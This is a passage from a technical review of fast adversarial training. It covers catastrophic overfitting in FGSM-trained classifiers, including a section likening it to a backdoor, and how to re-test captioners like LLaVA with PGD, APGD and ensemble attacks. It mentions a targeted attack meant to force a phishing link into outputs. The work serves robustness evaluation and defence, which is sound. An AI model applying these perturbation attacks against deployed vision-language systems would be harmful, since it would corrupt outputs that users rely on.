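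Even a 50-step attack can make a collapsed network look more robust than it is. Pan also developed a more elaborate one-step training method, and two of its four unprotected runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed. Those two networks classified about 92% of clean images correctly and about 25% under PGD with 50 steps, which could be mistaken for modest robustness. Under AutoAttack, a suite of four different attacks, they classified about 7.5% correctly.

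### Why do networks collapse?

Researchers have proposed several causes, four of which make reasonably distinct predictions:

| Proposed cause | How it would lead to collapse | What one should then observe |
|---|---|---|
| Poor gradient alignment | The loss curves so much within the budget that one gradient misjudges it | Gradients diverge before robustness falls, and keeping them aligned prevents the collapse |
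| Abnormal adversarial examples | On some images the attack backfires, and training on them makes it backfire on more | The number of such images jumps at the collapse |
| A hidden trigger | Perturbations contain a pattern that identifies the class, and the network learns to read it | FGSM images are at least as easy to classify as clean ones |
| Weight drift | The weights wander in a direction that barely affects the training loss | The training loss stays level while robustness disappears |

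Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed the alignment explanation in 2020. According to Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's summary of their results, plain FGSM training collapsed at budgets above 6/255 and training with random starts above 9/255, while a penalty on misaligned gradients prevented the collapse but required more computation. Pan's measurements fit this explanation well, since the cosine fell before the robustness did. But misaligned gradients are close to the definition of gradient masking, so the explanation mostly replaces the original question with the question of why the gradients diverge so suddenly.

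One of Pan's runs also fits it poorly, because well-aligned gradients on one set of images did not guarantee robustness on another. At the end of training, the cosine on held-out validation images was still 0.85 and accuracy on them under 10-step PGD was 59%, but accuracy on the test images under 50-step PGD had fallen to 25.6%. Pan interprets this as the network having memorised the validation distribution.

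Researchers also disagree about why random starts help. Wong and colleagues think they help by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves pixels only by the full budget, so the network learns to be robust at exactly those values, and PGD then finds errors in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think random starts help by making the average perturbation smaller. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested a version that no longer trims perturbations back to the budget, which can only make them larger. Accuracy under PGD rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and training worked at budgets up to 11/255 instead of 8/255. These gains are hard to explain if random starts help only by making perturbations smaller.

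They also mapped where the errors lie and found that, after an FGSM collapse, a new decision boundary appears along the direction of the perturbation, so a small step fools the network but the full step overshoots. This agrees with what Wong and colleagues saw. However, the network also collapsed when trained with one step of DeepFool, an attack that has no fixed step length. No such boundary appeared in that case, and the perturbations simply became too short to do harm. Collapse can therefore happen without overshooting.

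Abnormal adversarial examples do address why the collapse is sudden. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, uses the term for training images on which the attack has the opposite of its intended effect and fails to mislead the classifier. At first, the decision boundary is only slightly distorted and these examples are few. Training on them distorts the boundary further, which produces more of them, and this kind of feedback loop could plausibly escalate out of control within a few hundred batches. Lin reports that suppressing these examples prevents the collapse.

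That is less decisive than it sounds, because each of the four explanations comes with a remedy that its proponents found effective. A remedy could work either by addressing the real cause or by interrupting a later stage of the process.

The hidden-trigger explanation is related to label leaking. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor, which behaves normally until an input contains a secret pattern. In their view, the network develops a separate pathway for perturbations and reads the class from them. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 16/255, their collapsed ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 80.80% on clean test images, 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD-10. On training images, accuracy under FGSM was at least as high as on clean images,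 as the theory predicts.

Other parts of their evidence are harder to interpret. Before the collapse, perturbations for different classes formed separate groups, and afterwards the groups overlapped completely. Zhao and colleagues take the overlap as a sign of the separate pathway. But if perturbations for cats and dogs look alike, it is not obvious how the network could use them to tell the two animals apart. They answer that the perturbations still contain a weaker, class-specific component. A training term based on how far each perturbation lies from its class average did prevent the collapse, though the caution about remedies applies here too.

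Pan's weight-drift explanation conflicts with this most directly. If a network learns to infer the label from the perturbation, its training loss should fall. Pan tested networks from around the time of the collapse, interpolating in a straight line from a running average of recent weights to the current weights. Along the paths that ended in a collapsed network, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% in relative terms. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end, which suggests that minimizing it neither drives the network to collapse nor helps it recover.

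There are reasons not to treat this as a refutation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw FGSM accuracy rise suddenly at the collapse on both training and test images, which does look like a gain. Pan's paths also start from averaged weights. Averaging alone often lowers the loss, so the starting point may have been better than the actual network just before it collapsed, which could hide an improvement.

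The drift explanation also doesn't say why the weights drift. Pan's informal theory treats the drift as random, so averaging the weights should cancel it. The running average stayed robust during the collapse, at 44% to 46% under PGD-10. But Pan concedes that in plain FGSM training the drift has a consistent direction and eventually moves the average too. Resetting the weights to their average worked for Pan's own training method but not for plain FGSM training. The consistent direction must have a cause, which could be a feedback loop from abnormal examples or the model's tendency to rely on a trigger.

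We might also expect a separate pathway to occupy particular parts of the network. Pan tested this by taking the weights that had changed most, which accounted for a fifth of the total change by magnitude, and restoring them to their values before the collapse. Accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. So the damage is spread widely, but a separate pathway could be spread widely too.

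Some of these explanations are compatible. Drift could explain why training fails to undo the collapse, and misaligned gradients could explain why FGSM doesn't reveal it. The disagreement is over whether the collapse benefits the network, and the published measurements support both answers.

### What carries over to captioners

All these experiments on collapse used image classifiers, many of them trained on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs. A Vision Transformer with a language model attached may not fail at the same perturbation budgets as those classifiers.

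Still, Rashid and Rivas trained their captioner under conditions that have caused trouble for classifiers. They describe plain FGSM with no random start. Even on the lower reading, their budget is 12.75/255, well above the 6/255 at which plain FGSM training began to fail on CIFAR-10. They also mixed clean photographs into the training data, but that is not a reliable safeguard. Kurakin and colleagues trained on half clean and half adversarial images, and their model's accuracy was 3.0% under the ten-step attack.

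Networks trained at one fixed perturbation size ε can also become robust only at that size. Kurakin and colleagues noticed this and switched to drawing a random ε for each image.

If a captioner collapsed the way Pan's classifiers did, its clean BLEU score would rise, its score under FGSM would hold steady or improve, and its score under PGD would fall sharply, all within a fraction of an epoch. Rashid and Rivas published only one BLEU score for each model and dataset split, measured after training, and either a collapsed captioner or a robust one could have produced it.

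## When training on one-step attacks gives real robustness

One-step training can also produce real robustness. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with FGSM at 8/255 and tested it with AutoAttack, the suite of attacks that exposed Pan's collapsed networks. It still classified 46.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 48.2% for a network trained on ten-step PGD. A network that had only learned to defeat FGSM would have scored far lower. They had made only two changes to the network. Its first layer moved across the image two pixels at a time instead of one, and a smooth activation function replaced the usual one, which has a sharp corner at zero. The PGD network had neither change and might have improved with them, so the real gap may be wider.

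### How the remedies work

A random start moves every pixel by a random amount within the budget before the attack computes its gradient. Suppose the budget and the gradient step are both 8 levels, and the step is upward. A pixel that starts 5 levels below its original value ends 3 above it. One that starts 5 above would end 13 above, so the attack trims it back to 8. The network therefore trains on changes of many sizes. The noise may not need to be new each time. When Li and colleagues gave each image one noise pattern throughout training, accuracy under 50-step PGD was 45.2%, compared with 45.4% with new noise each time. But on a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, training with random starts ended at 0%.

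*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes N-FGSM as using stronger noise and not trimming the total change to fit the budget. If the budget is 8 levels and the noise can reach 16, the noise might move a pixel by +14 and the attack step by another +8, and the network trains on the full change of 22 levels.

Gradient alignment leaves the attack alone and adds a penalty to the training loss:

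$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)$$

Here η is random noise within the budget. The penalty is zero when the gradients at the original and noisy images point the same way. If the gradient keeps its direction throughout the budget, later attack steps would go the same way as the first, so FGSM is nearly as strong as PGD. The extra computation comes from differentiating through a gradient.

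A consistency penalty compares the network's outputs on the clean and the attacked image. Let z be the scores that the network gives each class on the clean image, before it converts them into probabilities, and z′ the scores on the attacked image. You and Lee prove that

$$L(z') \le L(z) + (z'-z)^\top \nabla_z L(z) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|z'-z\|^2$$

Say a two-class network gives the correct class a score of 2 and the wrong class 0, and an attack changes these to 1 and 0.5. The three terms on the right are then 0.13, 0.18 and 0.31, which add up to 0.62, above the loss under attack of 0.47. Training can lower the right-hand side by classifying clean images well and by keeping z′ close to z. Keeping them close plausibly discourages collapse, because a network that treats attacked images as a separate kind of input would give them different outputs. But the bound covers only the perturbation used in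 training, not a worse one that FGSM missed.

Early stopping on a PGD check can discard a collapsed network, though it doesn't prevent the collapse. After every epoch, researchers attack some held-out images with PGD, and at the end they keep the weights that did best. This check can fail, as it did for a selected network Pan describes, which had 43.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the held-out images and 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine between its one-step and multi-step attack directions was only 0.055, so measuring that too would have exposed the problem.

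The last remedy resets the weights to their running average. After every update, the average keeps 99.95% of its old value and takes the rest from the current weights, so it reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10. Pan's guard replaces the current weights with this average when PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, one run reset an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and it finished at 7.94% under AutoAttack instead of 50.61%.

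### One-step methods under AutoAttack

Papers on these remedies often use different networks, training schedules and data, so their scores are hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented 21 training methods in one codebase, including two multi-step references. They trained each method three times for 100 epochs at 8/255, without extra data, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet. The one-step methods all had weight averaging and early stopping on a PGD check. These are some of the accuracies under AutoAttack, in percent, together with Pan's guarded method, which followed the same protocol:

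| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 | 117 |
| Multi-step PGD, no averaging | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 | 116 |
| Pan's guarded method | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 | 63 |
| NuAT (consistency penalty) | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 | 49 |
| LIET (removes label information) | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 | 43 |
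| Gradient alignment | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 | 32 |
| Random start | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 | 32 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 | 33 |

On CIFAR-10, NuAT and LIET come within half a point of the better multi-step reference in about 40% of the training time. Pan and Yao conclude that one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, though this depends on which reference is used. N-FGSM beats PGD without averaging by more than three points, but averaging alone adds about six points to PGD. The one-step methods also used averaging, so PGD with averaging is the fairer comparison.

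The benchmark also holds the number of epochs equal, not the computation, so it doesn't show what multi-step training could achieve in 43 minutes. The closest comparison is Free-AT, which repeats each batch several times and uses the same gradients for the attack and the weight update. It reached 44.34% in 33 minutes, well behind the best one-step methods.

Pan and Yao helped develop LIET and reimplemented its competitors themselves, so their results call for some caution. But the general result doesn't depend on their own method, because FGSM-PGI, a one-step method from another group, scored 49.89% on CIFAR-10.

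### How often do runs still collapse?

Pan and Yao don't count the collapses, but Pan later counted them from the benchmark's training curves. He or she classed a run as collapsed if its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by more than 30 points in one epoch and then stayed below 10% for three epochs, while its FGSM accuracy remained above 30%. Eleven CIFAR-10 runs met this definition, about one in six if the curves cover all 63. On CIFAR-100, Pan could identify nine.

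Most of these collapses don't show in the table because the benchmark selects the best epoch and averages the weights. In seven of the eleven CIFAR-10 cases, the averaged weights never collapsed. This is probably why even plain FGSM has 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack in the table, although its current weights collapsed in Pan's own runs. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights collapsed in all nine cases, between 1 and 29 epochs after the current weights.

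A collapse can still show up as a large spread between runs. ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give those figures. Its average under 50-step PGD was a respectable 47.19%, so the failure would have been much easier to miss without AutoAttack.

The guarded method deals with this problem directly. All four of Pan's guarded CIFAR-10 runs finished between 50.19% and 50.61%, whereas half of the unguarded ones collapsed. But the guard intervened in only one of those four, so the four successes are weaker evidence for it than they appear. On CIFAR-100 it never intervened, so the 27.15% is due to the underlying training method, which combines two consistency penalties. Pan tried several penalty strengths and used the one with the best AutoAttack score, so a lead of 0.25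 points over multi-step training is weak evidence that the method is better.

### Does a remedy work on other images?

NuAT has the highest score of the benchmark's one-step methods on CIFAR-10 but one of the lowest on CIFAR-100. A likely reason is that a penalty strength that suits CIFAR-10 can be too high for CIFAR-100. When Pan tested a similar penalty at the strength that suited CIFAR-10, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 11.2% and recovered only after Pan greatly reduced the strength.

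N-FGSM shows a similar weakness on medical images. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers at 8/255 on the medical image collection PathMNIST. N-FGSM had 74.86% accuracy on clean images and 1.90% under AutoAttack. Their one-step method, SORA, adjusts the length of the attack step during training. It had 84.88% and 35.54%, with the settings they used on every other dataset. They searched for better settings for the older methods but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss elsewhere. Success on CIFAR-10 is therefore limited evidence that a remedy will work for a captioner, whose photographs are larger and more varied.

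### Why a small budget is safer

FGSM's straight-line estimate of the loss is nearly right over a short distance, even if the loss curves. Suppose a step of s levels changes the loss by 0.10s − 0.005s², where the first term is the straight-line estimate and the second is the bend:

| Step in levels | Straight-line estimate | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
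| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.60 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

With a step of 4 levels, the estimate is off by a fifth of its value, and with a step of 8, by two fifths. A step of 16 goes past the most harmful point, and a step of 20 does no harm.

Teymourian and colleagues derive a similar result for the direction of the attack. For short steps, the misalignment between the gradients at the start and end of the step (one minus their cosine similarity) grows roughly with the square of the step length. In their tests, a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255 had high accuracy against FGSM at 6/255 but much lower accuracy at 2/255.

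Training changes the curvature of the loss, so a small perturbation budget reduces the risk of collapse without removing it. Robustness at a small budget is also a weaker result, because a network that is robust at 2/255 may still fail at 8/255.

A remedy can also stop working when the budget grows. Li and colleagues trained a network whose first layer moves two pixels at a time, but without the smooth activation function. Its accuracy under 50-step PGD was 47.2% when they trained and tested it at 8/255, but 0% at 16/255. A small Vision Transformer that they trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM didn't collapse at either budget. They suspect this is because it divides the image into patches that don't overlap.

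That is probably the best argument for Rashid and Rivas's captioner, whose encoder is also a Vision Transformer. If their budget of 0.1 means 12.75/255, it lies within the range Li and colleagues tested, but if it means 25.5/255, it is well outside. Their captioner is also much larger and learns from sentences instead of ten labels, so the comparison makes real robustness plausible but doesn't establish it.

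### One, three or five steps in a multimodal model

Malik and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they varied the number of attack steps while training LLaVA to describe images and answer questions about them. They trained at 4/255 and tested at 8/255 with a strong ensemble of APGD attacks:

| Adversarial training of LLaVA | Captioning (CIDEr) | Question answering (%) |
|---|---|---|
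| None | 41.6 | 25.9 |
| One step | 42.1 | 27.3 |
| Three steps | 43.5 | 30.2 |
| Five steps | 42.7 | 29.8 |

The paper labels the scores in the step comparison as results on COCO and the question-answering dataset VQAv2, but they appear to be averages. Elsewhere it gives 43.5 as the average over COCO and Flickr30k, and 30.2 as the average over four question-answering datasets. The same model scores 56.16 on COCO alone.

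One-step training added little to this model's robustness, but did not ruin it. The captioning gain of 0.5 is smaller than the unexplained drop of 0.8 between three and five steps, and each dataset contributed only 500 images. Multi-step training has a clearer advantage in question answering, where three steps gained 4.3 points and one step gained 1.4.

Nearly all the robustness in captioning came from the vision encoder, which had already been adversarially trained on a huge collection of images and text. With an ordinary encoder and no adversarial training, the captioning score under this attack was 1.1. Malik and colleagues kept the robust encoder frozen during the training in the table. When they let it change during three-step training, the captioning score fell from 43.5 to 35.1. Rashid and Rivas likewise recommend freezing the encoder, but in LLaVA this preserved robustness that the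 encoder already had. The comparison of one, three and five steps doesn't show that one-step training can make a captioner with an ordinary encoder robust.

### What to look for in a paper

A gain from one-step training deserves more confidence when the paper reports the following:

- **A strong attack on the final model.** The test should use AutoAttack or a comparable attack at the full training budget, on images that played no part in choosing the epoch or the settings.
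- **Every run.** An average can hide a collapse, and a few good runs don't rule one out. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are still consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%.
- **A matched multi-step reference.** It should have the same network, weight averaging and method of choosing the epoch, and the paper should give training times for both.
- **The budget and pixel scale.** Without both, a reader can't tell whether the training took place in the range where one-step attacks tend to be reliable.
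- **The settings for each dataset.** If the researchers had to retune the remedy for every collection, its success on one says little about the next.
- **The encoder's history, for a captioner.** The paper should say whether the encoder was robust beforehand and give the robust score without further adversarial training.

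## Re-testing a captioning model with stronger attacks

A captioner can do well against FGSM without any defence at all. Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, attacked a LLaVA that had a 7-billion-parameter language model and no adversarial training. They used 1,000 COCO photographs and a budget of 8/255, and gave PGD and APGD 100 steps each:

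| Attack | CIDEr | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 119.02 | |
| FGSM | 95.55 | 20% |
| PGD | 22.84 | 81% |
| APGD | 12.54 | 89% |

Someone who tested only with FGSM would conclude that this undefended model keeps four fifths of its score under attack. FGSM can also exaggerate the differences between models. Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared four other vision encoders, whose scores ranged from 69 to 94 under FGSM but were all below 8 under APGD.

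Rashid and Rivas tested their captioner only with FGSM, so it needs to be re-tested with stronger attacks. The procedure is much the same for any captioner whose weights are available.

### Setting the budget

The pixel scale is the first thing to check because a mistake here weakens every later attack. CLIP's preprocessing, for example, puts pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, subtracts an average and divides by about 0.27. A budget of 8/255 then becomes about 0.12. If the tester adds 8/255 after the rescaling, each pixel changes by about two levels instead of eight. It is safer to attack the image on the 0-to-1 scale and treat the rescaling as part of the model.

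A re-test of Rashid and Rivas's captioner should cover both readings of their budget, 12.75/255 and 25.5/255, as well as 4/255 and 8/255 for comparison with other captioners.

### The caption loss as a target

Malik and colleagues attack the model by increasing the same word-by-word caption loss used in training. They write this loss as L(θ; x, p, y), where p is the prompt, such as "Provide a short caption for this image."

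A high loss doesn't always mean a bad caption. Suppose again that the reference is "a dog runs" and the model gives its words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives a loss of 3.22. An attack that lowers the probability of "a" to 0.01 raises the loss to 7.13, but the model may just write "the dog runs". Lowering the probability of "dog" to 0.05 raises the loss only to 5.30, but the model may now write "a cat runs". The tester should use the loss to find perturbations, then let the model write a caption for each attacked image and score it with CIDEr.

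Another option is a targeted attack, which tries to force a particular sentence, but it answers a narrower question. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried to make several versions of LLaVA output strings such as a phishing link. One version used TeCoA, a CLIP encoder with extra adversarial training on ImageNet. At 4/255 the attack never produced the target string, but it probably still damaged the captions, since this version's average CIDEr was only 65.2, compared with 94.0 on clean COCO photographs.

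### From one step to a hundred

PGD repeats a smaller version of the FGSM step and recalculates the gradient each time:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta; x_k, p, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π returns any pixel that has moved outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at 120 might move to 122, 124, back to 122 and eventually to 128, where Π stops it from going higher. The steps must be long enough to cover the budget. Ten steps of half a level move a pixel by at most five levels, so they can't reach the limit of eight.

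Adding steps doesn't help an attack that starts in the wrong place. In the invented masked model, the loss is 0.3 at the original input, 0.4 at +1 and 3.0 at −8. With steps of one level, PGD moves from 0 to +1 and then stays near there, however many steps it takes. If it starts anywhere to the left of −1, it moves to −8. A random start within the budget falls in that region 7 times in 16, so one start misses the error 56% of the time, while five independent starts all miss it only 6% of the time.

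APGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, largely removes the need to tune the step size by hand. It starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points. If too few recent steps have raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far. Each step also includes part of the previous movement.

To check that an attack has run long enough, the tester can double both the steps and the restarts and see whether the score still falls.

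### Several references, full precision and the worst result

CIDEr compares the model's caption with all five of COCO's references for a photograph. An attack on one reference, such as "a brown dog runs on the grass", may still let the model write "a dog is crossing a field", which scores well against another reference. The tester should therefore repeat the attack with several references.

Low numerical precision can also weaken an attack. Half precision stores each number in 16 bits, which saves time and memory but keeps only about three significant digits, so 0.9999 rounds to 1. If the model gives a correct word that probability, rounding can make the gradient zero, and the attack then can't use it to decide how to change the pixels. Single precision uses 32 bits and keeps about seven digits, enough to preserve such a gradient.

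After running all the attacks, the tester keeps the lowest score for each image. Suppose one attack reduces photograph A's score to 10 but leaves B's at 90, and another does the reverse. The average score under each attack is 50, but an attacker who can choose between them can reduce both photographs' scores to 10. This comparison requires a captioner that always writes the same caption for the same image. If the captioner picks words at random, the worst of twenty captions may be poor even without an attack.

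Malik and colleagues combine these ideas in what they call APGD-Ensemble:

1. Run APGD at half precision, using several reference captions.
2. Set aside the photographs whose captions already score below a threshold.
3. Attack the remaining photographs again at single precision.

Setting a photograph aside once its caption is bad enough saves a lot of computation. With 100 steps, five references and two levels of precision, a photograph could need 1,000 gradients, compared with one for FGSM. But the final score may be somewhat higher than the true worst case, because continuing the attack might have made some captions even worse.

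### AutoAttack's losses and captions

For classifiers, AutoAttack is a ready-made procedure of this kind. It combines two versions of APGD with FAB, which searches for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which tries random square patches and needs no gradients. One version of APGD raises the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. The other uses the difference of logits ratio, which in its basic form is

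$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the network's score for the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are its highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first label is correct, the ratio is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not change the ratio, but it reduces the cross-entropy from 0.14 to about two billionths, leaving almost no gradient to follow. DLR therefore still works on a network that masks its gradients only by making its scores very large.

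A caption, by contrast, is a series of choices from a vocabulary of many thousands of words. Cross-entropy extends easily to captions as a sum over words, but one would have to calculate DLR for each word and add the results. FAB needs a boundary, so someone must choose the CIDEr score below which a caption counts as wrong. Square Attack is easier to adapt because it only needs a score to lower, which could be CIDEr.

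Wang and colleagues used APGD with both losses to test CLIP as a classifier, and a staged attack like APGD-Ensemble to test captions. Malik and colleagues also tried a different family of attacks, based on work by Carlini and Wagner. Their adversarially trained LLaVA did about as well against these as against APGD, which makes it less likely that its robustness is specific to one attack.

### From a single run to the ensemble

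Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA with different vision encoders. FARE and Sim-CLIP start from CLIP and add a short period of adversarial training on ImageNet that keeps their features close to CLIP's. ViT-B/16 also had its adversarial training on ImageNet, but without CLIP as a starting point. The AdvXL encoders had adversarial training on a huge collection of web images and text, and AdvXL-G then had more on ImageNet. These are the CIDEr scores on 500 COCO photographs, with both attacks at 8/255:

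| Vision encoder | Clean | Single APGD run | APGD-Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.30 | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.31 | 29.34 | 11.34 |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.80 | 38.06 | 14.96 |
| FARE | 108.69 | 48.55 | 17.91 |
| AdvXL-G | 108.42 | 72.16 | 45.30 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.31 | 80.96 | 53.14 |

The encoders rank in the same order under both attacks, so the single run would have been enough to pick the best one. But it made FARE look much more robust than it is. FARE kept 45% of its clean score in the single run and only 16% under the ensemble. AdvXLCLIP-L fell from 67% to 44%, a smaller relative loss.

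A single attack run can also hide a difference between models. On the question-answering dataset OKVQA, LLaVA's accuracy after a single run was almost the same with FARE (22.92%) as with Sim-CLIP (22.96%). Under the attack ensemble, it was 8.08% with FARE and 12.80% with Sim-CLIP.

The 8/255 budget is twice the 4/255 that FARE was trained for. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the ensemble at 4/255. LLaVA with FARE scored 35.14 on COCO, still less than a third of its clean score of 117.26, while LLaVA with AdvXL-G scored 76.59.

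Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable, even when the attacks are similar. At 8/255, Wang and colleagues measured 30.4 for LLaVA with FARE, well above the 17.91 in the table. Wang's team used different photographs and probably FARE at its original resolution, whereas Malik and colleagues had retrained it for larger images.

### Signs that an attack has failed

A high score may mean that the model is robust or that the attack didn't work. Some results point to the second explanation:

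- FGSM does more damage than PGD or APGD at the same budget.
- The score stops falling as the budget grows.
- Perturbations computed on another model do more damage than perturbations computed on the model itself.

FGSM's perturbation lies within the budget, so a multi-step attack that does less damage has missed something it could have found.

The budget test has a clear end point at 128/255, where an attacker can turn every photograph into the same plain grey, because no pixel value is more than 128 levels from the middle of the range. The captioner must then write the same sentence for all of them. Its score may stay slightly above zero, since a vague sentence shares words with many references, but it can't exceed the score of the best single sentence.

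For the transfer test, Malik and colleagues computed perturbations on four versions of LLaVA and tried them on all four. These are the CIDEr scores on COCO at 8/255:

| Perturbations computed on | Tested on CLIP | Tested on FARE | Tested on AdvXL-H | Tested on AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.95 | 114.07 | 108.35 | 109.75 |
| FARE | 44.90 | 19.13 | 105.25 | 104.55 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.79 | 96.62 | 44.13 | 95.12 |
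| AdvXL-G | 113.79 | 100.19 | 93.09 | 46.57 |

Each version did worst on perturbations computed on itself, as expected if its gradients are informative. The one-step-trained classifier that Tramèr and colleagues examined did not show this pattern. The pattern does not prove that a model's gradients are informative, because an attack that finds only some of the model's errors can still do more damage than a transferred one.

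Bhagwatkar and colleagues' results show how messy these checks can be in practice. These are the COCO scores of the same undefended 7-billion-parameter LLaVA at three budgets:

| Budget | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 96.79 | 18.54 | 30.20 |
| 8/255 | 95.55 | 22.84 | 12.54 |
| 16/255 | 101.98 | 10.08 | 13.88 |

Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a perfect attack would never give a higher score at a larger budget. But the score rose under PGD at 8/255, and under FGSM and APGD at 16/255. At 4/255, APGD was also weaker than PGD, the simpler attack.

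This model was not adversarially trained, so adversarial training can't have masked its gradients. The attacks may have got stuck on some images, or the tables may contain mistakes. The paper's figures for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA at 4/255 look like copying errors, since the FGSM scores are identical to the clean scores and most of the PGD and APGD scores match the smaller model's. The large drop at 8/255 is better supported, because Malik and colleagues found an even lower score (6.34) with a single APGD run on a similar model.

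### A defence that changes the prompt

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also proposed a defence that needs no training. They added text before the usual request for a caption and tested LLaVA on attacked COCO photographs at 8/255:

| Added text | Clean | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 119.02 | 12.54 |
| A warning that the image could be perturbed | 112.78 | 91.46 |
| A statement that the image is perturbed | 64.11 | 54.05 |
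| An unrelated sentence about clouds | 108.00 | 88.45 |
| A random string of characters | 120.90 | 94.61 |

Adding one sentence seems to have undone most of the attack's effect. But the random string worked slightly better than the warning, so the warning's meaning can't be the main reason. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that models attend more to their inputs when the inputs are hard to relate to each other.

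A simpler explanation may be that the perturbations stopped working when the prompt changed. The attack's loss includes the prompt, and the researchers appear to have computed the perturbations with the original prompt and reused them with the new ones. Similarly, perturbations computed on one model often fail on another.

When Malik and colleagues tried similar prompts against APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder improved only marginally. Even this test was lenient, because they didn't adapt the attack to the new prompts, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knew the prompts might do more damage. An attacker could easily adapt the attack by putting the new prompt into the loss, or by averaging the loss over several prompts if the captioner used a different one each time.

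Malik and colleagues did adapt the attack in this way for another defence, which adds random noise to the image before captioning. They averaged the attack's loss over several noisy copies of each image. The noise still raised the near-zero scores of LLaVA with CLIP to about the level of robust models. It also raised the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for clean and attacked images from 0.53 to 0.71, which suggests that small random changes partly undo the perturbations. However, the researchers don't claim that the defence would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of it.

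### Adversarial training with a fragile encoder

Rashid and Rivas recommended freezing the vision encoder and training only the text decoder. Malik and colleagues tested something close to this. They froze LLaVA's ordinary CLIP encoder and adversarially trained the language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder, using three attack steps at 4/255. These are the average CIDEr scores over COCO and Flickr30k:

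| | Clean | Single APGD, 4/255 | Single APGD, 8/255 | APGD-Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial training | 54.8 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0 |

Training cut the model's clean score by nearly half and made it less robust, even at the budget used in training. The reported score of zero seems slightly too low, since the model scored 1.26 on COCO and 0.38 on Flickr30k, but it had clearly failed. Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial training on a LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, and describe the result as "a completely crashed model".

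One likely reason is that a decoder can't restore information that the encoder has lost. Suppose an attack changes a photograph of a dog so that the encoder gives it the same features as a photograph of a cat. The decoder then receives the same input for both, so it can't write "dog" for one and "cat" for the other, however well it is trained.

FGSM rarely seems to go that far. The undefended LLaVA still scored 95.55 under FGSM, so the features must have kept most of the information about the photographs. A decoder could plausibly learn to compensate for what was lost. The results of Rashid and Rivas and of Malik and colleagues may therefore both be right, since decoder training could help against FGSM but fail against APGD.

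Other experiments also suggest that robustness depends on the encoder. Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA on COCO under a single APGD run at 8/255. It scored 75.58 with AdvXL-G as its only encoder and 10.88 with both AdvXL-G and ordinary CLIP. Bhagwatkar and colleagues combined CLIP with another encoder, DINOv2, and attacked only the image that went to DINOv2. The score fell from 113.75 to 5.99, even though CLIP received the clean photograph. However, these language models had no adversarial training, so they had no chance to learn to rely on the undamaged features.

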